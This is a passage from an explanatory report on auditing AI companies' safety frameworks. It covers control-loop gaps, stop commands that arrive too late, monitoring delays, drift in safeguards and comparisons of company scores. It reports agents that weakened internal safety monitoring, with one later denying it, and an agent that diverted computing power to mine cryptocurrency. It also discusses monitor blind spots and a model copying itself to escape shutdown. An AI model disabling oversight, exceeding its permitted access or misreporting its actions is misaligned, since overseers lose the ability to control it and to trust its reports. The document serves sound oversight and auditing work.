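A safety framework is a similar document, since it sets out in ordinary prose who is supposed to do what. Carlucci and colleagues combined the frameworks with system cards, risk reports and the relevant laws into a single plan for their generic developer. They then analyzed the plan in two passes.

The first pass uses only those official sources. It produced a model with 21 rows, each of which describes one control loop. Here are three of them, in simpler words:

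| Who acts | What they do | What they act on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human code reviewer | Approves or rejects code changes | The company's shared code | The change itself, an AI reviewer's comments and test results |
| Executive in charge of safety | Lets staff use a model before its full audit is complete | The decision to deploy internally | Absent |
| Absent | Pauses or restricts a model if confidence in it falls | Permission to use the model | Absent |

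An element is "absent" if the loop needs it but the official sources do not specify it. Carlucci and colleagues leave these cells empty because a plausible guess would hide the gap. They make an exception for practices so common that their omission from the sources would mean little.

The 21 rows yielded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents are fairly detailed about everyday enforcement, such as access controls and code review. Most gaps there concern quantity, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. The documents give much less detail about who makes the rules and keeps them up to date.

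No company publicly names who is responsible for four of the actions: maintaining the policy on what a model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so somebody at each company presumably handles them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally, but object that outsiders cannot check.

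**Enforcement rules that nobody maintains.** The sandbox enforces a policy on what agents can reach, but the documents do not identify who writes it. The same is true of the access controls, the list of commands that agents may run without approval, and the automated tests that guard security-related code. Suppose engineers ask for one sandbox exception a week, each for a good reason. After a year there are 52, and agents can reach much of the company's network. Code reviewers have checked each change, but nobody is responsible for checking their combined effect.

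**Authority to widen deployment but not to narrow it.** The executive in charge of safety can let staff use a model before its full audit, but no one is named who can withdraw that permission. This is the weakest of the three patterns, because another row in the same table has the executive deciding to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. Still, no one is named who would pull back a model already in use when confidence in it drops. OpenAI has since partly filled this gap in practice, because its August monitoring system relies on staff to pause agents.

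In the second pass, the analyst compares what the plan requires with evidence from elsewhere, such as operational research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and gives each requirement one of three verdicts. For example, the plan may require someone to review all the sandbox exceptions together. The verdict is "evidenced" if researchers who studied the company describe a monthly review, "violated" if a former employee produces records showing that exceptions piled up for a year without such a review, and "unknown" if there is no good evidence either way.

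The auditor then turns each unknown into a request for disclosure. Here the auditor would ask who reviews the exceptions, how often, and when they last did so. These questions are more useful than a note that the policy is vague, because the company can answer them and the auditor can report a refusal. Carlucci and colleagues do not publish how many requirements received each verdict, so readers can't tell how much of the generic developer's safety depends on things outsiders can't check.

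An auditor should not attribute the 50 gaps to any particular company, because the combined plan includes controls that only some developers have described. For example, the automated tests for security-related code come from one of Anthropic's risk reports. A single company's documents could easily have more gaps than the combined plan, so an auditor has to rebuild the model for the company being audited.

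### From a loss to a stop command that comes too late

STECA finds missing parts of loops. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) asks how a complete loop could still fail to keep people safe. The analyst starts with the losses to avoid, draws the control structure, and then considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe:

- the controller does not take the action when it is needed
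- the controller takes it when it does harm
- the action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the action stops too soon or goes on too long

Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen. One chain from the study runs as follows:

1. Loss: people lose control over the company's own code or infrastructure.
2. Hazard: the safeguards do not match what the model can do or how independently it works.
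3. Constraint: the safeguards must always be at least as strong as the model requires. If they fall behind, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model.
4. Control action: the safety team can stop a running copy of the agent.
5. Unsafe version: the team gives the stop command after the agent has already done harm.
6. Possible causes: the team saw the problem but had to wait for approval, or the warning was stuck in a queue.

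This can happen without any part of the chain breaking or anyone being careless. An auditor who read "the safety team can stop any agent" would correctly grade it as a firm commitment. An auditor using STPA would also ask whether the team can stop the agent in time.

Carlucci and colleagues went through seven control actions this way and found 22 unsafe versions. With help from a language model, they wrote about 250 scenarios and condensed them into 35 types. In one type, automated systems have already received the agent's harmful output when the stop command arrives. In another, the agent stops but a process it started keeps running. A policy that commits the developer only to "stop the agent" does not cover either type.

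Carlucci and colleagues also list a hazard in which agents act faster than the company can detect problems and step in. This hazard seems to fit the late stop command best, but their table does not link the two. An auditor should add the link, because the constraint for this hazard includes a practical remedy, which is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the checks catch up.

### How much an agent can do before an alert

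Badly timed actions are a particular problem with AI because agents can work much faster than the people supervising them, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out. The size of the problem is easy to estimate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. Carlucci and colleagues give no figure for how fast agents act, so assume one action every 10 seconds, purely for illustration:

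30 minutes × 60 seconds ÷ 10 seconds per action = 180 actions

An agent working at that speed could take 180 actions before anyone received an alert. This assumes the 30 minutes start with the harmful action. If they start when the session ends, as OpenAI's description suggests, the delay can be much longer, because some agents work for hours at a time.

| Case | Delay | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
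| The 30 minutes start with the harmful action | 30 minutes | 180 |
| The harmful action comes 10 minutes into a two-hour session, and the 30 minutes start when the session ends | 140 minutes | 840 |
| OpenAI's August targets for alerts and investigation | 60 minutes | 360 |

In the second case, the agent takes 660 of the 840 actions in the same session and the other 180 in whatever it does next. A policy that promises review "within 30 minutes" could mean either of the first two cases.

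Most of these actions, such as opening a file or running a test, would be harmless. The risk is that one of them can't be undone, and a single action might be enough to send customer records to an outside server. The company could slow the agent down, but to allow no more than five actions during a 30-minute delay, it would have to limit the agent to one action every six minutes, which would make the agent useless for most work.

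Holding only risky actions disrupts the agent's work much less than stopping it entirely. The agent keeps writing code, but its changes do not go live and it gets no new passwords until the monitor has reported. If a policy provides for monitoring after the fact but includes no such hold, that omission could matter more than the length of the monitoring delay.

### How working controls wear away

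In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst assumes that every control works as designed, then considers whether ordinary variation in people's work could still add up to harm. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel created FRAM to show how complex organizations really operate. According to *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022), the analyst lists the activities in a system and examines how they influence one another.

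Carlucci and colleagues modeled four activities: a developer gives an agent a task, the agent writes and runs code, tests and reviewers decide whether to accept the code, and a monitor checks the session. The company's computing infrastructure and policies form the background to these activities. The analyst describes each activity by up to six features: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Variation in one activity can spread to another that uses its output. For example, the monitor's risk score is meant to inform the reviewer, but the monitor runs after the session ends, so the reviewer may accept the code before the score arrives.

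The analysis produced four patterns:

- **Correlated drift.** The same set of policies governs the developer, the agent, the reviewers and the monitor. Pressure to work faster loosens all of them together. Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers handles more and more code. The company still has several safeguards on paper, but a problem that gets past one will probably get past the others.
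- **Model swaps.** A new model can replace the old one overnight, while the monitors still expect the old one's behavior.
- **A codebase full of the agent's own work.** Agents read existing code before they write more. After some months, agents may have written much of the code, the tests and the documentation. If they consistently make a certain mistake, the tests that should catch it may contain the same mistake.
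- **Reviews that follow the agent's explanation.** The agent submits its code with an account of what the code does. A reviewer who reads the account first tends to confirm it instead of judging the code independently.

The first two are the most useful to an auditor because each points to a commitment the policy should contain. The company could guard against drift by committing to review all exceptions together on a fixed date, and against model swaps by committing to recalibrate its monitors before staff get a new model. It is harder to say what a company should promise about a codebase that agents have mostly written, beyond having people write some of the tests.

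Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that all four patterns come from reasoning about a diagram and that nobody has yet shown they occur at an AI company. They discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was about ordinary software quality. But they state rather flatly that the agent's explanation will sway even a careful reviewer, and somebody should test that claim.

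FRAM doesn't fit AI agents perfectly. It normally treats technology as predictable and people as variable, but agents vary about as much as people do and work at machine speed, so Carlucci and colleagues had to override this assumption. A more serious limit is that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best and nobody is trying to get around the controls, which is not a safe assumption about current agents. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. The four patterns therefore cover only part of what could go wrong.

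### Whether fault trees deserved to be rejected

Safety engineers have several older methods. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forward from a starting event to its possible consequences. A bow tie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and controls in between. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component could fail. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines a process with well-defined steps for departures from what its designers intended.

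Carlucci and colleagues rejected all five. They argue that trees and bow ties trace harm back to a failed part and need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. FMEA mostly misses harm that arises from how components interact. HAZOP needs clearly defined steps and does not account for an adversary. They also ruled out numerical risk models because the data for them does not exist.

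These are good reasons if the aim is to find missing owners or slow erosion. A fault tree could include a stop command that comes too late, but only if the analyst has already thought of it. In STPA, the analyst has to ask about timing for every action.

But Carlucci and colleagues go too far in rejecting the older methods. They fault HAZOP for ignoring adversaries, yet FRAM has the same weakness. They also cite Koessler and Schuett (2023), *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, for the methodological case against the older methods, but that paper is more favorable to some of them. Koessler and Schuett do set aside fault trees and event trees as possibly too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, but they advise companies to start with bow ties and use STPA to expand on complex issues.

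One of their examples is a model that copies itself. On the left of the bow tie diagram, the causes include access to extra hardware, and the controls include requiring several people to approve that access. On the right, the consequences include copies that escape shutdown, and the controls include automated searches for copies. An auditor could quickly draw this diagram and notice that a policy has many controls for preventing self-copying but none for limiting its consequences.

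Limited evidence suggests that STPA finds more causes than older methods. The *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more. Koessler and Schuett are more cautious and suggest that it may find different causes, not simply additional ones.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. With STPA, the students identified more safety requirements but took longer. They rated the three methods about equally easy to use, although an experiment this small could have missed a real difference. The systems were also well-understood machines, very different from a company full of AI agents.

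Researchers in other fields often combine methods. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* describes a comparison on mobile robots in which STPA did better than bow ties, but the researchers still recommended using both. Using both seems right for safety frameworks too, because a bow tie suits a sudden event that the auditor can name, such as a model copying itself, while the newer methods suit risks with no obvious starting point.

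### What to do with fifty gaps

Two auditors with the same documents would probably draw different control structures and find different gaps. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as one defensible reading. They also used language models to suggest scenarios and patterns, which could have skewed what they considered. As with grading statements, two people can do the analysis separately and compare results. A gap that both find deserves more confidence, but one that only one person finds may still be real, because the other may have missed it.

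Public documents also describe work as the company intends it, which may not be how people do it. A policy might require an engineer to approve each risky command, but an engineer busy with something else might click "approve" without reading it. The study cites a report from Anthropic that developers often approve some code changes and simple commands automatically. An auditor with access to a company could ask its engineers to draw the control structure themselves. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) did something similar for public algorithms, asking participants to map the system and then using the map in its own STPA.

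Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because they lacked the data to estimate how likely or severe each problem was. By contrast, *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a radiotherapy study, prioritized scenarios by how much they interested the local department. The researchers conceded that the results were subjective and would not carry over to other departments.

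Still, a company that receives a list of fifty unranked gaps may fix only the easiest ones. Auditors can rank the gaps roughly without estimating probabilities. They could start with gaps in something the law requires, such as the missing owner for incident reports. Next would be gaps where no later safeguard would catch the failure, such as having nobody to pause a model, followed by gaps that have a working backup.

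### Operational measures to request

A framework can show that a control exists, but an auditor needs figures from daily operations to tell whether it still works. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies disclose these figures regularly. The measures below include their suggestions on coverage, delay, workload, review quality and exceptions. The last two rows and the idea of planting flaws in code extend those suggestions.

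| Measure to request | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of agent sessions that the company monitors, and which kinds it does not | Agents doing risky work where nobody is looking |
| Time from a harmful action to the alert, and from the alert to the stop | Stop commands that come too late |
| Agent-written code changes per human reviewer | Reviewers with too little time for each change |
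| Share of deliberately planted flaws that reviewers catch, with and without the agent's explanation | Explanations that mislead reviewers |
| Number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules | Access that keeps growing |
| Days between the arrival of a new model and the recalibration of its monitors | Monitors that still fit the old model |
| Share of tests that agents wrote | Agents setting the standard for their own work |

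The auditor should check what each figure leaves out. For example, Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. If its agents ran a million sessions a day, about 1,000 would still go unmonitored. The exceptions are concentrated in custom and local setups, where unusual work may be more common. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff review roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week, but whether that is a lot depends on how many sessions the agents ran.

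Trends are often more informative than single figures. Suppose a reviewer handles 20 agent-written changes a week in January and 60 in June, under the same rules and in the same hours. The company has kept every promise in its framework, but each change now gets a third as much review time. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so a company might publish only totals and show the details to an auditor in confidence. The framework should at least commit the company to collecting the figures, and an auditor can check the published text for that commitment.

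## Scoring whole policies and comparing companies

An audit of one framework can end with hundreds of verdicts on statements and a list of fifty gaps. Few readers will go through them all, so auditors often combine them into a single grade, especially when they want to compare companies. The usual method is a weighted average. The auditor gives each item a score, multiplies it by a weight that reflects its importance, and adds up the results:

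overall score = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …, where the weights add up to 1

In a weighted average, a strength can make up for an unrelated weakness. Suppose an auditor gives half the weight to documentation and half to the ability to stop a dangerous agent. A company that scores 90% on documentation and 10% on stopping agents gets 50% overall, the same as a company that scores 50% on both, although the second company is far better prepared for an agent that does something dangerous. An auditor can prevent this by setting a minimum score for essential items, so that a company that can't stop its agents fails regardless of its other scores.

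### Seven grades and no total

The rubric that Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2024 keeps the grades separate. It has seven criteria in three groups:

| Group | Criterion | What the grader judges |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptable |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether the framework allows for uncertainty |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet |
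| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to meet them |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework |

The rubric also has 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. One indicator for credibility is whether a clear causal path leads from the framework's threat models, thresholds and tests to an acceptable level of risk.

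Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion, any improvement would be marginal, and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses, and an F means almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues concede that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart.

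The paper suggests three ways to apply its rubric. In a survey, outside researchers grade the framework independently. In a Delphi study, graders also discuss their reasons at a workshop and can then revise their grades. In an audit, a third party gets access to confidential information and key staff. Only an audit seems adequate for grading compliance and empowerment, because a published framework contains little evidence of whether an engineer could actually halt a launch.

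Alaga and colleagues don't weight the criteria, though they acknowledge that some probably matter more than others. A reader who averages the grades gives all seven equal weight, which can be misleading. One of their five sample frameworks gets an A for transparency, Bs for empowerment and external scrutiny, a C for robustness, Ds for credibility and compliance, and an E for feasibility. If an A counts as 5 and an F as 0, the average is 3, or a C. But the D for credibility means that the framework might not keep the risk acceptable even if the company followed it perfectly, and the A for transparency doesn't change that.

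### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

In the SaferAI study from December 2025, Stelling and colleagues calculate a total. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, for 780 judgments in all. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A criterion gets 0% if the company's framework never mentions it, 25% if the framework covers it partially with few details, and 75% if the coverage is thorough with minor gaps. The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because the researchers wanted to distinguish a complete absence from a token mention.

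The criteria fall into the four parts of the approach by Campos and colleagues: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each part counts for a quarter of the total score, and the researchers weighted the criteria within each part by how important they considered each one.

One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency between companies and for sound reasoning, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Because the checkers started from someone else's scores, their agreement can't show how independent coders would have scored the policies. But the team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so companies and critics can contest any of them.

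The overall scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. This table adds three results that matter especially for agents:

| Company | Overall | Finding unknown risks | Setting a risk tolerance | Measures against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 16% | 30% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 22% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 4% | 22% |
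| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 3% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 9% | 5% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 10% | 23% | 38% |

An average score can hide a gap in a company's policy. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, ranks third overall, mainly because of its governance, but its framework has almost nothing on loss of control. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework, but G42's rank still warrants some caution.

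**Unknown risks.** Nine of the twelve companies score zero on whether they commit to looking for risks outside their existing lists before release. Amazon and G42 get a little credit for indicating that red-teaming (having testers try to make a model misbehave) might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA for saying it may test for "emerging risks". This is a serious gap for agents, because a company that tests only for weapons and hacking could miss two agents learning to approve each other's flawed work. Meta does better on monitoring deployed models for new risks, scoring 63%, though its process starts only once a model can carry out a whole threat scenario.

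**Risk tolerance.** No company defines its risk tolerance by combining a severity with a probability, as in the study's example of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Several companies describe the outcomes they want to avoid. xAI, for instance, specifies more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but only for misuse, and sets no tolerance for loss of control. In its framework at the time, Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set risk acceptance criteria for misalignment, saying that its thresholds there were exploratory. Both policies therefore had no limit for harm that an agent might cause without anyone asking for it.

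The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%, the lowest in the risk treatment part. OpenAI scores highest because it describes what its safeguards should achieve, such as making a model unable to carry out severely harmful tasks on its own. However, it gives no measurable standard for deciding whether they have achieved it. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that its models were safe but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind said it was "actively researching approaches". Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect honest uncertainty, since nobody has solved the problem. But a company still researching its safeguards may already be running agents without them.

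These measures also make up only 3.75% of the total score (the product of the weights at each level, 25% × 50% × 30%), and the search for unknown risks makes up another 5%. A framework could lose every point on both and still score 91%. An auditor concerned with the risks of agents should therefore look up these scores directly and rely less on the total.

### What copying the best practices would achieve

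The last row of the table shows what Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling". They took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combined those scores with the usual weights. The result is 54%, three times the median. It is a useful answer to the claim that stronger commitments are impractical, since at least one company has already put the commitment for each practice in writing.

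The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest for governance (20% against 75%) and smallest for risk analysis (17% against 39%). Stelling and colleagues suggest that the two areas have different problems. Companies could already adopt governance practices from banking or aviation, such as risk officers, board committees and internal audits, but most haven't. For risk analysis, the methods may not exist yet.

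The 54% is probably a slight overestimate, because taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select any that the researchers set too high by mistake. Also, 16 of the 65 best scores come from companies outside the five that the researchers treat as the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues note that a company may find it easier to publish an ambitious promise if its models are unlikely to trigger it.

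For agents, the more important limit is that copying other companies' best practices would not help much. A company that adopted them all would still score only 10% for finding unknown risks, 23% for setting a risk tolerance and 38% for measures against loss of control.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas that matched their expertise.

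The experts chose for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, using the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0:

| Company | Overall grade | Points | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
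| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. If five experts graded an area, a B instead of a C from one of them would have raised OpenAI's score there by 0.2 points and its overall score by about 0.03, enough for a C+.

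OpenAI's grade is lower than the C+ it had in the previous edition, but the institute added two indicators and one expert between the editions, and either change could account for such a small difference. Similarly, Anthropic had the best score in every area in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It now leads in five of the six because OpenAI overtook it in risk assessment, although both companies have a C+ there.

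The indicator most relevant to agents is "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions". To score well, a company needs concrete plans for detecting and preventing misaligned behavior during internal use, with published methods and capability thresholds that trigger them. General statements about monitoring don't count. The evidence for Anthropic includes a promise to log all critical AI development activity and have AI systems analyze the logs, and the evidence for OpenAI includes its monitor for internal coding agents.

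This is one of four indicators for existential safety, the area with the worst grades. If the experts weighted the four equally, this one would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall grade, or about 4%, close to the 3.75% that SaferAI gives to measures against loss of control. The two best-known comparisons therefore give the control of agents so little weight that a company could improve it greatly and hardly move in the rankings.

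The experts' comments are more useful here than their grades. They noted that companies rarely examine the risks of internal deployment. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it reported that this testing ended after the model was already in broad use inside the company. The institute recommends finishing outside testing before broad internal use. One expert also criticized companies for relying on research into a model's inner workings, because "detection is not prevention". The same criticism applies to a monitor that raises an alert after an agent has acted.

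The index also spreads evidence about agents across different areas. An agent that Alibaba was training diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and a firewall flagged the activity before the research team found it. The institute filed this under current harms, where Alibaba got a C-, and the experts gave the company credit for its response. An auditor interested in agents would also count the incident as evidence about internal monitoring, and would judge it less favorably because the research team did not detect it first.

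### Why the rankings disagree

Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also places Google DeepMind well ahead, at 2.01 points to Meta's 1.32.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each project counts. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute give credit for safety research, model documentation and other work outside the framework, while Stelling and colleagues count only the framework. Stelling and colleagues judged that Meta's framework made firmer commitments on modeling how harm could occur and on monitoring after release. They found more discretionary language in Google DeepMind's, such as the statement that a safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary".

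That can't be the whole explanation, because the index also grades frameworks separately. For those grades, it uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but the experts still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. They were reading newer documents, since both companies had published new versions in April 2026. They could also weight the indicators as they liked, and readers can't tell how much difference that made because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

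Even the newest comparison goes out of date quickly. The index lists version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic had released version 3.3, which revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The index's grades also don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in. Stelling and colleagues scored an older version of the policy, 2.2.

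SaferAI has repeated its ratings several times. The first edition, in October 2024, also counted system cards and research papers, so its scores aren't comparable with later ones. SaferAI was rating frameworks on 65 criteria by July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a new round. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ranking again in July 2026, so the percentages from December describe the older texts.

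### How the weights change the order

Stelling and colleagues give their four parts equal weight. That is a judgment like any other, and someone worried about agents might reasonably care more about safeguards than about governance documents. Because the scores are public, anyone can test what happens. Here are the four parts for Meta and Google DeepMind:

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
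|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 |

With equal weights, Meta's average is 85 ÷ 4 = 21.25, and Google DeepMind's is 82 ÷ 4 = 20.5. Doubling the weight of risk treatment means counting that score twice and dividing by five:

- Meta: (23 + 27 + 20 + 20 + 15) ÷ 5 = 21.0
- Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 27 + 27 + 12) ÷ 5 = 21.8

The order reverses, and a much smaller change would also reverse it. If risk treatment counts *w* times as much as each of the other parts, the companies tie when 65 + 20*w* = 55 + 27*w*, so *w* is about 1.43. Google DeepMind moves ahead once risk treatment makes up more than about 32% of the total weight, compared with 25% under equal weighting.

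The lead at the top is just as fragile. This table doubles each part in turn:

| Part with double weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 33.3 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Risk identification | 32.6 | 33.0 | 21.6 | 20.8 |
| Risk analysis | 31.6 | 32.2 | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| Risk treatment | 35.6 | 34.2 | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| Governance | 37.2 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

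OpenAI ranks first if either identification or analysis counts double. But Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two under all five weightings, G42 is always third, and Cohere is always last. So the study supports the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI had the most complete frameworks of the twelve, but not that Anthropic's was better than OpenAI's.

A single scoring judgment can matter as much as the weights. The commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short makes up 3.25% of the total score. Meta got 50% for it, even though its threshold applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. A stricter reader might have given Meta 25%, which would have lowered its total by 0.8 points, slightly more than its lead over Google DeepMind.

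Auditors who publish a ranking should run this kind of test themselves and report a range of ranks for each company. They could describe Meta and Google DeepMind as tied, then explain that Meta did better on risk modeling and Google DeepMind did better on safeguards. Most readers would find that more useful than knowing which company came fourth.

### Presence, quality and the choice of benchmark

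The study scores whether a company makes commitments, not how good they are, so a company could get credit for hiring outside auditors who lack the expertise to find anything. Stelling and colleagues reply that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work. They also argue that a low score is still informative, because it means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

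The reply is fair but incomplete, because the scale also rewards detail. Amazon got 74% for protecting its models from theft, the best score of the twelve, partly because it spent nearly three pages on security and named its encryption standards. A one-line rule barring agents from the internet might score poorly, although it could protect people better than pages of description. High scores therefore need checking too. An auditor can apply the six tests for adequacy to the few commitments that matter most and report the results beside the score.

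The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel are free to judge quality, which is an advantage, but readers mostly have to trust the experts' judgment. SaferAI publishes the reasoning behind each of its scores, so readers can check it and disagree.

The other main objection is that the benchmark comes from older industries, which had decades to develop their methods. Any AI company would look bad by that standard, and a median of 18% might show little except that the field is young. Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark because regulators, investors and the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies. They add that the 54% ceiling shows companies could do much better now.

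This answer is convincing for governance, because appointing a risk officer doesn't require new science. It is weaker for risk analysis, where even the best practices combined score only 39%. A low score there could mean either that a company hasn't tried or that nobody knows how to do it. The study would be fairer to the companies if it separated those two cases.

The benchmark is also too lenient about agents, in that none of its 65 criteria specifically covers how quickly a company can stop an agent or how it limits an agent's permissions. A company that wrote excellent rules on both would probably gain only a point or two under the current weights.

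## Checking the statements against what the company does

A developer could earn full marks from SaferAI for its written rules on agents without following any of them. Checking whether a company does what it says takes access, time and money, so an auditor can't do it for every statement. The best commitments to check are the few whose violation would do the most damage.

### Testing one commitment

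A developer's policy might say, "We will monitor every agent that staff run on our systems, and our safety team will suspend an agent within 30 minutes of a serious alert." This contains two statements, one about coverage and one about speed. Before requesting anything, the auditor should write down what would count against each, because an awkward finding is easy to explain away later.

| Evidence | What to request | What would support the commitment | What would refute it |
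|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The monitoring procedure, the list of exempt tools and the records of past alerts | The procedure defines "serious" and names who can suspend an agent | A manager has exempted a tool that agents use |
| Interviews | Separate conversations with an on-call engineer, a manager and someone who builds agent tools | The engineer describes a recent suspension that matches the records | The engineer describes an alert that sat overnight |
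| Log samples | Agent sessions from the company's computing bills, to compare with the monitor's records | Every session appears in both | The monitor has no record of a session |
| Live demonstrations | A harmless agent that tries to alter a decoy log when the team isn't expecting it | The team suspends the agent in time | The agent is still running 30 minutes after the alert |

Each kind of evidence is incomplete. Documents describe what managers intended, which may differ from what staff do. Engineers know which shortcuts people take, but they may misremember or want to protect a colleague. Some systems may not keep logs, and a successful demonstration shows only that a control worked once.

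The monitor's own records leave out any session it missed, so an auditor who samples from them can't find gaps in its coverage. Computing bills are a better source for the log sample because they should include those sessions.

A random sample can still be too small. If the monitor misses 0.1% of sessions, a random sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including a missed one. But suppose all the missed sessions come from custom setups, which account for 1% of sessions. The monitor then misses one in ten custom sessions, and a random sample of 30 custom sessions has about a 96% chance of including a missed one. The auditor should therefore ask engineers which setups are unusual before drawing the sample.

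In the demonstration, the auditor should record when the agent acts, when the alert arrives and when the agent stops, because the commitment covers only the time from the alert to the stop. If the alert takes four hours to arrive and the suspension takes another 20 minutes, the auditor would report that the company met its commitment but that the commitment is inadequate.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, recommends a similar approach. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Outside reviewers have often had less evidence than the table assumes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The nonpublic evidence for that review included five passages missing from the public version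 of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. All of this was the company's own account, but METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence, which lets readers see what they are taking on trust.

Access can also change how an auditor reads a claim that is literally defensible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR read the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor needs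 a verdict for such cases, perhaps "supported but misleading", because neither "true" nor "false" would be fair.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

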